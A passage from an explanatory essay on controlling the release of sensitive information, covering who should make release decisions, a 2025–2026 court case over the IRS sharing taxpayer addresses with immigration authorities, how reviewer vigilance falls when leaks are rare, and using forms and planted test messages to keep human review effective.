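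The medical officer should not always make the final decision either. He may take the blame for a leak but not for a shortage at the depot, which would bias him toward withholding information. The 9/11 Commission found the same bias in intelligence agencies. Someone responsible for the whole operation should hear appeals and regularly read a sample of both refusals and releases.

### Do human reviewers stay attentive?

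A dispute over tax records strengthened the case for human review. After the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of taxpayers' information, Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing it with other agencies except under strict conditions. In July 2025, the IRS began processing requests from Immigration and Customs Enforcement for the addresses of up to 1.28 million people. According to *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026), the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it was not a real postal code. The IRS released 47,289 records before a judge stopped it.

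A federal appeals court upheld the injunction on 8 September 2026. Judge Cornelia Pillard objected that the IRS had automated the process without individual review "or any other means of ensuring compliance" with the law. Her wording seems to leave room for software that actually tests the legal conditions. Manual review would be hard, because 1.28 million requests at one minute each would take one full-time reviewer about 21,000 hours, or roughly 12 years.

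There is good reason to doubt that such a reviewer would stay alert, and the Anthropic figures mentioned earlier support that doubt. The users' loss of attention is worrying, although the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may be harmless.

Reviewers are more likely to miss leaks when leaks are rare. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a simplified version of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Reading messages is a different task, so these rates may not carry over exactly, but a reviewer who almost never sees a leak is in a similar position.

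This is another argument for forms. Suppose a reviewer reads 400 messages a day and four contain something that should not leave. At the 30% miss rate, about one leak a day would get through. If forms safely handled 360 routine messages, the reviewer would see only 40, including the same four. Because one message in ten would then contain a leak, the 16% miss rate would apply, and about two leaks would get through every three days. The review would also take two hours instead of the 20 calculated earlier.

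An agency can measure its reviewers' attention by occasionally adding test messages that contain a planted secret, much as airports insert false images of weapons into baggage scans. The software must block these messages even if a reviewer approves them. The tests also mean that reviewers see bad messages more often, which may help them notice real ones.
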